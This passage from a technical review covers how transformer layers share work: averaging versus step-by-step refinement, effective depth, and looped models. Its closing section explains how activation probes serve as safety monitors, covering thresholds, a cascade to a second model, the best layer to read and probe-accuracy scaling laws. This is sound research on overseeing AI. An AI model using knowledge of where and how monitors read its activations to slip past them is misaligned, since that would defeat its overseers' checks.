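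The trained students matched both predictions. With the smooth teacher, the exponent approached 3 by the end of training. With the random-walk teacher, it stayed close to 1, and the students' updates resembled those in Pythia. They were similar in size across layers, roughly inversely proportional to the network's depth, and nearly at right angles to the updates in neighbouring layers.

A further test changed the students' layers so that each first estimated the vector halfway through its step, then used that estimate to compute the full update. This is a standard way to follow a smooth curve more accurately. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher but stayed near 1 with the random-walk teacher.

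The toy model can therefore distinguish finer steps from averaging, but only once training has converged. With the smooth teacher, the exponent was also close to 1 early in training, and it stayed low for much longer when the correct answers put most of their probability on a few outputs. In text, too, a few words often have most of the probability of coming next. Liu and colleagues argue that incomplete training is an unlikely explanation for the language model result, because their formula has a separate term for training data. That argument holds only if the formula correctly separates the effects of training and depth.

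Neighbouring updates were more closely aligned in the smooth teacher's students than in the other students, but they were still far from parallel. Large angles between updates in Pythia are therefore weaker evidence against a smooth path than they first appear. Neither teacher builds features in a hierarchy, so the experiment cannot test the account based on levels of abstraction.

### Why attention might lead to averaging

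In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why layers would produce similar estimates. They trained small attention-only networks on sets of examples, each pairing an input with a numerical label. In the easy task, the network can label a new input by copying the label of the closest example. In the difficult task, it has to average the labels of the two closest examples.

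The researchers compared two kinds of attention. Linear attention weights each example by its raw similarity score, so less relevant examples can still contribute substantially. Standard, nonlinear attention applies the softmax function, which exaggerates differences between scores. With scores of 10, 5 and 0, linear attention would weight the examples 2 : 1 : 0, while softmax would give the first more than 99% of the weight.

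| | Easy task | Difficult task |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Loss falls with depth at a rate that depends on the data | Loss stops falling after one or two layers |
| Nonlinear attention | One layer is enough | Loss falls roughly as 1/depth toward a floor |

On the easy task, linear attention first learned the directions along which the inputs vary most, and needed many more layers to learn those along which they vary less. With nonlinear attention on the difficult task, estimates improved at similar rates along both kinds of direction. Peng and colleagues think this is why the exponent stayed near 1 whatever the structure of the data.

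In the main nonlinear model, every layer reads the same unchanged examples, and the output is the average of the layers' predictions. This makes it possible to split the loss exactly. Let e₁, …, e_L be the errors of the L layers on one problem. The error of the network is their average, so the mean squared error is

R = (1/L²) × average of (e₁ + … + e_L)²

Multiplying out the square gives L terms in which a layer's error multiplies itself and L(L − 1) terms in which it multiplies the error of a different layer. If A is the average of the first kind and C the average of the second, then

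R = (1/L²) × [L × A + L(L − 1) × C] = C + (A − C)/L

C is the error that the layers share, and averaging cannot remove it. A − C measures how much their errors differ, and averaging divides that part by the number of layers. With C = 0.02 and A = 0.10, a network with 8 layers has an error of 0.02 + 0.08/8 = 0.030. With 16 layers the error is 0.025, and adding more layers can never bring it below 0.02. If all the layers made identical errors, C would equal A and extra layers would not help.

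As Peng and colleagues point out, this split does not by itself imply that loss falls as 1/depth, because A and C could change with depth. In their experiments, both C and A − C approached constants. C rose slightly with depth toward the loss floor, so the layers of a deeper network shared a little more of their error, which offset some of the benefit of averaging.

To see where extra layers help, the researchers tested a one-layer and a 256-layer network on 10,240 new sets of examples. The one-layer network was slightly better than the 256-layer network at picking out the right examples in its easiest cases, but made much larger errors in its hardest ones. A deep network can combine many selection rules that fail on different cases, while a single layer must apply one rule to every case.

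The main model averages its layers by design, so it cannot show that a network would learn to average rather than use depth in other ways. Versions closer to a standard transformer are more informative. When labels and inputs shared one residual stream, so that each layer used the results of earlier layers, loss still fell roughly as 1/depth beyond moderate depths. When the examples could also exchange information, the trend remained for averages of two labels, but loss levelled off after a few layers for averages of 16. Averaging across layers may therefore matter most when a prediction depends on a few specific tokens.

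### How averaging differs from sequential refinement

Averaging and sequential refinement can both improve an estimate gradually. Suppose the correct value is 1 and the estimate starts at 0. In a four-layer network that averages, the layers' guesses might be 1.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 0.9. Each layer adds a quarter of its guess, so the running totals are 0.35, 0.53, 0.83 and 1.05. In a network that refines sequentially, each layer might close half the remaining gap, so the estimates are 0.5, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94.

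A refining layer must read the current estimate to compute its correction, while an averaging layer needs only the original information. If we raised the estimate by 0.4 after the first layer, the refining layers would shrink the added error to 0.05 by the end, but the averaging layers would add the same amounts as before and leave it at 0.4.

Existing experiments on language models support a mixture of explanations. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, layers depend only weakly on one another, as we would expect if error fell through averaging. But Patrawala and colleagues found that when they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's contribution changed in response.

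Models that repeat a block of layers give another kind of evidence. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained language models that run a block up to eight times and found that r repetitions were worth about r^0.46 separate blocks, so four repetitions were worth about 1.9 blocks. Repetition would only reproduce the same errors if the block ignored the current estimate, and it might help as much as adding new blocks if the block performed a general refining step. The measured gain lies between these two cases, so repeating a block helps, but layers with their own weights evidently contribute something that repetition does not.

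The two processes also differ in where the estimate should form. Under pure averaging, the residual stream at layer 8 holds the sum of eight attempts, whether the network has 8 layers or 16. The sum is smaller in the deeper network, but a probe can adjust for scale. If nothing else in the stream interferes, the probe should be equally accurate at layer 8 of both networks, so the estimate would form at the same layer index. On a smooth path, it would instead form at the same relative depth. We cannot tell from small updates alone which rule a deeper model follows.

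### Other ways to get the same law

Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same loss curve and similar updates. Some sequential processes come close to the same inverse law. In the LISTA networks of Gregor and LeCun, where each step corrects the last, eight steps cut the squared error to about a sixth of its one-step value, compared with an eighth under an exact inverse law. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed linear-attention networks whose layers act as successive steps of gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly corrects a guess. The depth exponent in their theory depends on the data, and for some data it is 1, which is the inverse law.

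Averaging and sequential steps can also occur together. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that very deep residual networks with random starting weights approach an ideal network whose vector follows a smooth path. Each layer of the real network takes a step along a noisy version of that path. If D is the length of the vector, M the number of units in each layer and L the number of layers, the difference from the ideal network is at most proportional to

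1/L + √(D/(ML))

The first term comes from taking steps of finite length, and the second from random differences between layers. In most transformers M is comparable to D, so the second term is roughly 1/√L and is larger than the first in a deep network. If the loss grows with the square of this difference, the loss falls as 1/L, the same rate as for averaging. But the layers still move the vector along a path in order, while the noise in their steps averages out. The theorem covers a fixed number of training steps, and the experiments that confirm its rates used very small networks, so it shows a possible mechanism but doesn't show how language models actually work.

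The architecture may influence which process a network learns. *DepthBench* (2026) compared transformers with about the same number of parameters but different shapes. Making an ordinary pre-norm model deeper and narrower improved it little or made it worse. Models using either of two newer designs for the residual connections consistently improved with extra depth. Their layers also did more varied work, and the order of the layers mattered more. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary residual connections may favour averaging over building on earlier results.

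### Groups of layers with different roles

Averaging alone cannot explain why error falls on a task whose steps depend on one another. The transformers that Doshi and colleagues trained on artificial grammars needed a minimum number of layers to predict well, because averaging many attempts at the first step does not complete the second. Liu and colleagues accept a weaker form of the compositional account, in which layers form groups with different roles and the layers within each group average their attempts at its role. Adding layers would then enlarge the groups rather than increase their number.

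In one example, Pythia 12B received the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle". Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" made the model fail. The original vector was then restored at one layer and one token at a time. Restoring a vector at the landmark's name helped in an earlier group of layers, and restoring the one at "downtown" helped in a later group. The first group seems to recall facts about the landmark, and the second to extract the city.

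Within each group, the benefit of restoring a vector varied from layer to layer, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of noisy, redundant attempts. The evidence is weak because it comes from one sentence and one sample of noise. They tried six Pythia models, but the smaller ones rarely predicted "Seattle" even without the noise. They also compared their result with earlier experiments on three other models and found that the groups span roughly the same share of the layers in each model.

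If groups grow in proportion to depth, an estimate that depends on an earlier group would stay at roughly the same relative depth, even though the layers within each group only average. This would also fit the linear maps between Qwen models, where layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best.

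## Do harder problems use more layers?

If a deep language model uses its extra layers as additional sequential steps, it should use more of them on a ten-step problem than on a two-step one and reach its answer at a later layer. If the layers mostly average similar attempts, or always spread one fixed computation over the whole network, the model should use about as many layers on easy problems as on hard ones. An estimate could then form at the same layer for every input.

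### Measures of effective depth

The number of layers that do substantial work is a model's effective depth, but researchers measure it in several ways. Csordás and colleagues use a depth score. It summarises their layer-skipping experiments in one number. If e(l) is how much skipping layer l at earlier tokens affects the tokens that follow, the score is

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. If only layers 10 and 20 mattered, and layer 20 mattered three times as much, the score would be 17.5.

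Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) use three other definitions in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* and divide each result by the total number of layers.

| Measure | Layer that counts as the effective depth |
|---|---|
| Cosine | Where layers switch from mostly erasing features in the residual stream (negative cosine) to mostly strengthening them (positive cosine) |
| Lens difference | Where the gap between the logit lens prediction and the final one falls below half its largest value |
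| Lens overlap | Where the overlap between the lens's five most likely tokens and the final five first exceeds 30% |

The two lens measures track when the output settles, while the cosine measure tracks how layers change the residual stream. The depth score counts only computation that affects later tokens, so it would miss a computation that starts and finishes at the token where the model gives its answer.

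### A depth that barely changes with difficulty

Csordás and colleagues calculated the depth score for two sets of questions, using 20 examples at each level of difficulty. MATH contains competition problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE contains questions that require chaining together a known number of facts. The score did not rise with problem difficulty or the number of facts.

Csordás and colleagues also replaced one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average, to find out how many layers the model needs that token for. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the tokens until about the middle of the network. If it had solved the problem step by step, it should have needed the numbers for later steps until deeper in the network. They conclude that the models use a fixed amount of depth regardless of the problem.

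The flat depth score is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average can stay the same while the range of layers grows. If an easy problem used layers 15 to 25 equally and a hard one used layers 10 to 30 equally, both would score 20. Qwen 3 32B also used its layers differently from the other models. Its early layers seemed to work independently, and it began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40.

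Hu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME, listed from easiest to hardest. The table shows the cosine ratio for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

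In all four models, the ratio is highest for GSM8K, the task of medium difficulty, so it does not simply rise with difficulty. It also changes little with model size. On GSM8K, the switch comes at the 21st layer of the 7B model and the 47th of the 32B model. If the switch stayed at the same relative depth, it would come at the 48th layer of the larger model. It would come at the 21st if the layer number stayed the same, and at the 57th if the distance from the output did. The larger model therefore seems to spread this change over its extra layers, although it is also wider.

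Models that reason at length did not use more of their layers either. Hu and colleagues compared the Qwen models with versions trained on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, the switch came at the same layer in the 32B base model and its reasoning version. The reasoning models probably do better because they write more tokens, and each token gives them another pass through all the layers.

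But the lens measures can be erratic. For the smallest reasoning model, the lens difference put the effective depth at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so a shift of a few layers could easily go undetected.

### Chains of family relations

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) controlled difficulty more closely by giving language models short stories with two to ten family relations. For example, after "Anna has a son called Ben. Ben has a sister called Clara. Therefore, Clara is Anna's", the next word should be "daughter". The answer is always a single token, so the model cannot write out its reasoning first.

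Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token of each story. In every model, family words became very likely about two-thirds of the way through the network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for stories of every length but remained low. In some of the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

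The number of layers does not seem to explain the difference. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, the same as the 1.5B model and fewer than the 3B model's 36. The smaller models show no delay on long stories, perhaps because they rarely solve them.

Some models also reach the right answer and then lose it. On stories with ten relations, the lens accuracy of Phi-4-Reasoning, a 40-layer model from Microsoft, reached 50% in the intermediate layers but was 10% at the end. The final prediction was often a fill-in blank. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because they did not use the prompt format the model was trained to expect. The two lens measures that Hu and colleagues use compare each layer with the final output, so in such cases the effective depth they give could fall after the layers where the correct answer was readable.

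To see when information moves between tokens, Curth and colleagues also used activation patching. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then ran the changed story again, but copied in the vector from the original story at one token and one layer. If D is the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the new one, the recovery is

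(D after copying − D in the changed story) / (D in the original story − D in the changed story)

If D is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 1 after copying, the recovery is 0.5. Copying the vector at the changed word works only until other tokens have picked up its information, and copying the one at the last token works only after the information has arrived there.

In longer stories, information usually left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the last token earlier, though not in stories with more varied relations. The models may therefore handle longer chains partly by starting at earlier layers. These tests used at most 30 stories per setting and included wrong answers, so they show at which layers information moves but not whether the model reasons correctly.

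### Training on the task

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. In one version they trained all the weights. In the other they applied LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights, only to attention. Both versions learned to solve stories of the lengths they had trained on. In both, patching showed that longer stories made the model start combining information earlier and finish later.

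The logit lens showed that in the fully trained models, especially the larger ones, correct answers appeared at later layers for longer stories. In the LoRA models, they appeared at similar layers for every length. However, full training destroyed the models' general language ability, and their accuracy fell on stories with 11 to 15 relations. The LoRA models kept their language ability and handled these longer stories well.

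Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models did worse on longer stories because they had already learned to use their full depth, leaving no spare layers. They also think that a model's need to process ordinary language limits which layers it can use for reasoning, since layers that seem unused on a puzzle may be necessary for other text.

When Csordás and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the overall effects of skipping layers suggested much deeper computation, but in individual problems the change was mostly limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer. Small models they trained on arithmetic from scratch did use later layers for later steps. Pretrained models may therefore use similar depth for easy and hard problems partly because of what they learned in pretraining, and not only because of the transformer design.

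### Agents working over several turns

In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) studied language models working as agents, using tools and reading the results over several turns, on tasks involving research, programming and tables of data. When they skipped layers of Qwen3-30B-Thinking during a programming task, the effects in the first turn were mostly local. By the fourth turn, skipping a layer affected many more of the later layers, and layers 10 to 45 had become much more important for later tokens. The pattern also appeared in two other sets of tasks and in a second model.

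Later turns are longer as well as harder, and the extra length could explain some of the increase. Cui and Luo report the largest effect found at any position in the text. Suppose each position has a 1% chance of showing a large effect. A search of 100 positions would find at least one 63% of the time, and a search of 400 would find at least one 98% of the time. Effects could therefore seem stronger in later turns even if the model processed every token the same way. To rule this out, we would need to compare easy and hard turns of the same length.

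Cui and Luo also used the three measures from Hu and colleagues, but reported results by type of task instead of by turn, so their results do not show whether effective depth grows as the agent works. The choice of measure made a large difference for the two Qwen3 models, whose effective depth was 40% to 42% of the network by the cosine measure and 92% to 98% by the lens measures.

### Why the studies disagree

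Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a hard problem. A difficult MATH problem may require an unusual idea instead of a long chain of steps. A model that writes out its solution can also do one short step at each token, so even a long solution may not require many layers for any single token. In the family stories, the model can't spread the steps out this way because it has only one token for the answer.

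Averaging over tokens can also hide a real difference. If 10 tokens in a 200-token solution needed five more layers than usual, the average would rise by only a quarter of a layer. Curth and colleagues think this helps explain why Hu and colleagues found no effect. The depth score partly avoids this problem by taking the largest effect at any token, but an easy solution with one difficult token could then score as high as a hard solution.

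The family stories are the best test of the three because they vary the number of steps while keeping the answer the same length. Even on these stories, only some pretrained models show a delay, and it is only several layers. We might not expect a much longer delay, because a network that combines neighbouring relations in pairs might need only three more rounds for ten relations than for two. Harder problems can therefore use more layers, but most of a pretrained model's layers do not seem to be reserved for them.

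### Models that repeat their layers

A looped language model runs the same block of layers several times. Researchers can change its depth by changing the number of passes, while its weights, width and training data stay the same. This isolates the effect of depth better than comparing ordinary models of different sizes.

However, adding passes to a trained looped model cannot show whether a deeper network would stretch its computation over more layers. Unless the block receives a signal about how many passes remain, the extra passes can improve, preserve or damage an estimate, but they cannot change when it first formed. To test for stretching, researchers would have to train separate models with different numbers of passes.

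Csordás and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and MoEUT, a design that reuses its layers, on arithmetic. The ordinary model used more of its layers for the answer when it was not also trained to predict the question. MoEUT used more of its depth even when trained to predict both. When trained to predict only the answer, MoEUT solved 63% of problems longer than those in training, compared with 48% for the ordinary model. When trained to predict the question too, MoEUT solved 36%, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, so deeper computation did not always give better results. The findings about depth come from inspecting only four examples.

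Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that repeating layers helps with long computations. They trained small networks on nested arithmetic and tested them on the longest expressions in each set. The first four networks in the table each run 12 layers in total.

| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
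| 12 different layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, run 6 times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |

A network with 12 different layers could copy the looped three-layer network's solution by repeating the same weights four times. Its low score on the longest expressions therefore shows that training failed to find a good way to use its layers, rather than that it had too few. Looping did not help networks memorise more facts, so its advantage seems to come from combining information over several steps.

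### More passes for harder questions

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two ordinary layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. The repeated block computes

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

Here, e is the processed input, s(i) is the state after pass i, and the first state is random. With 32 passes, the model runs 132 layers in total. The researchers varied the number of passes during training, averaging about 32, so that the model would work at many depths.

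Easier tasks generally needed fewer passes. On SciQ, a test of basic science, accuracy was 84.8% after 4 passes, 91.5% after 8 and 93.5% after 32. On the harder ARC Challenge, it was 23.0%, 32.5% and 38.2% after the same numbers of passes. With no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on the ARC Challenge levelled off after 8 to 12 passes, but with 25 to 50 examples it kept rising until about 32.

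The number of passes does not always match how difficult people find a problem. Geiping and colleagues also let the model stop once its prediction had nearly stopped changing from one pass to the next. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more passes on average than high-school mathematics. A prediction can also stop changing while it is still wrong, so stopping early does not show that the question was easy for the model.

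Zhu and colleagues trained their Ouro models to decide when to stop, using a gate that estimates after each pass whether another would help. On MMLU, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached about 66% accuracy with an average of 2.5 passes, compared with about 67% when it always used four. Many questions therefore seem to need fewer than four passes.

### Do the estimates converge?

A repeated block converges if its state approaches a fixed point, where another pass would leave it unchanged. For example, if each pass halves a number and adds 1, starting at 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. Any other starting number also leads to 2. If each pass only adds 1, the number keeps growing and doesn't converge.

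In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for up to 128 passes. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops soon settled. These three models feed the original input back into the looped block at every pass. Ouro does not, and its states kept drifting. In tests, untrained networks were never stable without this repeated input, and some were unstable even with it.

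To test the effect of stability more directly, Blayney and colleagues trained small models that multiplied the old state by a fixed factor at each pass, like the factor of one half in the example above. They trained the models with at most 16 passes. Beyond that limit, predictions stayed about equally good with a factor of 0.25, but with a factor of 1 the states kept growing and the predictions got worse.

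The training method also affects how well a looped model works with extra passes. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, trained models with exactly five passes and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when training had adjusted all five passes together, but by at most 2% when the training signal had reached only the last two. Adjusting all the passes together probably lets the block learn a sequence that works only when it ends at the fifth pass, much as training fits a LISTA network to a particular number of steps.

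The Ouro results show what can happen without convergence. Zhu and colleagues trained the final models with four passes but tested them with up to eight.

| Passes | MMLU (1.4B base model) | OlympiadBench (2.6B reasoning model) | AIME 2025 (2.6B reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 68.6% | 40.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 75.6% | 50.7% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 76.4% | 50.3% |
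| 6 | 65.8% | 69.2% | 46.0% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 39.3% | 24.3% |

The extra passes did little harm on MMLU but much more on the two tests that require long solutions. Small errors at each token could build up over a long solution, but those two tests also used a different model, which could explain the difference. In either case, extra passes through a block do not necessarily help with hard problems.

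Even in Huginn, different tokens settle at different times. Huang and colleagues counted a token as settled once its vector changed by less than 2% at every later pass. Some tokens settled before others that preceded them in the text, and a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with the number of passes it needed. Geiping and colleagues found slow convergence on the key words of a question. Some tokens never reached a fixed point and instead moved in loops or drifted in one direction. *Solve the Loop* describes a design that handles these differences by repeating the block until its state has nearly stopped changing, instead of for a set number of passes.

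A vector can settle without becoming a better estimate, so we also need to know what probes can read from it. Blayney and colleagues trained probes on Huginn to pick the correct answers to multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten passes and then levelled off, as we would expect if the block refines an estimate until it converges. But these probes read answers to questions, and an estimate of a world state, such as the position on a game board, might converge at a different rate.

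Blayney and colleagues found that each layer in the block usually converges to its own fixed point, so the vector then goes through the same cycle of changes on every pass. A probe trained on the second layer of the block could therefore work at the second layer of every later pass but fail at the third layer.

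## At which layer should an internal monitor read?

In most measurements, the best layer to read lies between the middle of the network and the end, but its position depends on the model and on what the monitor has to detect. In the Qwen2.5 models, the best layer stays at roughly the same relative depth when the network has more layers. In a smaller set of Qwen3 models, it stays at roughly the same distance from the output.

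### How a probe becomes a monitor

A probe returns only a score, so a monitor also needs a threshold and a response, such as blocking the answer when the score exceeds the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each threshold on labelled prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

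Another version of the monitor used two thresholds. It passed requests that scored below the lower threshold, flagged those that scored above the upper one, and sent the rest to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read every request, because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

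The choice of layer has little effect on how much computation a monitor needs. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a linear probe needs 3,584 multiplications to score one token at any layer, while the model has 7.6 billion weights. Reading an earlier layer also saves little time, because the remaining layers run within a fraction of a second. The choice of token matters more, because a probe on the last token of a request can raise an alarm before the model has written anything.

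The choice of layer mainly affects how accurately a probe can read the model's estimate and whether the model is still using that estimate. An early layer may hold only a rough estimate, and a late layer may have lost one that was clear earlier.

### The best layer in seven Qwen2.5 models

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. One of their six tasks was to tell true statements from false ones that differ only in the answer, such as which military branch a person served in. For this task, they tested a linear probe at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labelled statements. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0.

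| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers left before the output | Error reduction compared with the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 67% | 8 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 64% | 10 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 75% | 9 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 68% | 9 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 65% | 17 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 70% | 19 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 80% | 16 | 0.018 |

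The position of the best layer seems to depend much more on a model's depth than on its size. The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers, and the 7B model's best layer is only one layer later, even though it has about five times as many parameters. The 3B model is smaller than the 7B model but has eight more layers, and its best layer is eight layers later than the 7B model's.

The 14B and 32B models have vectors of the same length, so they come closer than most pairs to a test of depth alone. If we start from layer 31 of the 14B model, the best layer of the 32B model should be 31 if the layer index is fixed, 41 if relative depth is fixed, and 47 if distance from the output is fixed. The measured best layer is 45, which rules out a fixed index but fits neither of the other rules exactly. The 32B model's layers must also be larger, because it has more than twice as many parameters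 but only a third more layers.

These results cover only one task and one kind of probe. The probe read a formatting token that comes after the statement, so attention had to carry information about the statement to that token before the probe could detect it. The best layer may partly reflect when this information arrives, which could be later than when the model first computes whether the statement is true. Monitors also usually run on models trained to follow instructions. Wu and Wei found that the truth probe's error was 13% to 40% lower in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models than in the base models.

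For their main experiments, they compared probes at only some layers, which in most models were 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of the way through. In all seven Qwen2.5 models, at least one of these positions is within two layers of the best layer in the table, so a short search would have come close.

### Distance from the output in Qwen3

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tried to detect when Qwen3 models give wrong answers. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a few learned vectors to its input, which makes the relevant information easier for a linear probe to read. They used general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). The table shows the median best layer across the three datasets.

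| Model | Layers | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 19 (68%, 9 left) | 19 (68%, 9 left) |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 25 (69%, 11 left) | 25 (69%, 11 left) |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 53 (83%, 11 left) | 57 (89%, 7 left) |

They conclude that distance from the output describes the best layer more consistently than relative depth does. To compare the rules on both sets of results, we can give each rule one fixed setting and measure its average error in layers.

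| Rule | Qwen2.5, truth | Qwen3, before the answer | Qwen3, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always read layer 19 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Read 70% of the way through | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Read 10 layers before the end | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

A fixed layer index fails on both sets. Relative depth is somewhat better for Qwen2.5, and distance from the output is better for Qwen3, but most of the evidence for either rule comes from the largest models. In the 28-layer models of both families, the best layer is 18 or 19, and the two rules give almost the same layer. In the 64-layer models, the best layer is 45 for truth in Qwen2.5 and 53 or 57 for wrong answers in Qwen3. These two models are also about the same size, so the gap must come from something else, such as the task, the training or the type of probe.

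The best layer probably depends partly on the task. Averaged over the Qwen3 models, the best layer after the answer was 15 layers before the end for TriviaQA, 9 for GSM8K and 3 for MedQA. That is a difference of up to 12 layers between datasets, while the three models' median distances from the output differed by at most 4. A monitor placed by the distance rule could still be far from the best layer for a particular kind of question.

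Some of the best-layer results are also unreliable. On medical questions, the ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.514 for the smallest model, which is almost chance. When no layer works, which one scores best is mostly luck, and with only three datasets, one such result can change the median.

### Middle layers and irregular peaks

Other work finds the best layer closer to the middle. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the activations of several language models as general summaries of text on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised to the model's training objective, such as predicting the next token.

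The best layer for a safety classifier also varies between models. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trained classifiers on Llama activations to recognise unsafe requests. The middle-to-late layers worked best in the Llama 3.2 family, but the best layer in Llama 3.1 8B was slightly before the middle. Whether a request is unsafe often depends on its topic and wording, and a model may represent these in earlier layers than the truth of an obscure fact.

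Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report the most irregular results in *Detection Without Correction*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly before it began its answer.

| Model | Layers | Relative depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 9% |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 45% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 47% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 59% |
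| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 85% |

Neither depth nor size explains this pattern. The best layers in two 24-layer Pythia models are almost half the network apart, and the largest Pythia model peaks earlier than the 1.4B one. But the probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.66 before the answer. Each model answered only 500 questions, so an AUROC of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.025, which could move the peak between layers of similar accuracy. Roy and colleagues warn that the result for Pythia 410M, where the best layer is the input embeddings, may be an artefact of how they extracted the activations.

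The advantage of these probes was that they worked early. In Qwen2.5 7B, the model's confidence in the words it wrote predicted wrong answers better than the best probe did (AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.67), but that confidence is available only once the model has started to answer.

### Predicting a monitor's accuracy

Wu and Wei also found two scaling laws that predict how accurate a probe will be, though not which layer it should read. The first gives the lowest error a probe can reach with plenty of labels:

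E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters. For truth judgement in Qwen2.5, using a probe that reads every layer, A is about 0.147 and α about 0.216. Each doubling of the model's size therefore lowers the error by about 14%. The second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the error is 0.5, which is chance. As D grows, the last fraction shrinks and the error approaches E(N). The constant B, about 3,400 here, determines how many labels this takes. For the 7B model, the law gives an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000, close to the limit E(N) of 0.095.

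Both laws also held for the other tasks and model families, with different constants. When fitted to the smaller models of a family, the first law predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Before collecting labels for a new model, a developer could therefore estimate whether a monitor is likely to be accurate enough.

More layers do not seem to make a probe more accurate if the model's size stays the same. Three pairs of tested models have the same number of layers within each pair but different sizes. The probe that reads every layer had on average about 30% lower error in the larger model, as the law predicts from size alone. The researchers also predicted each model's error from the other models. Predictions based on the number of layers were typically off by about 34%, compared with 24% for predictions based on the number of parameters, and using both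 did not help. These models were not trained to isolate depth, but the results give no reason to expect a better monitor just because a model has more layers.

### One layer or all of them

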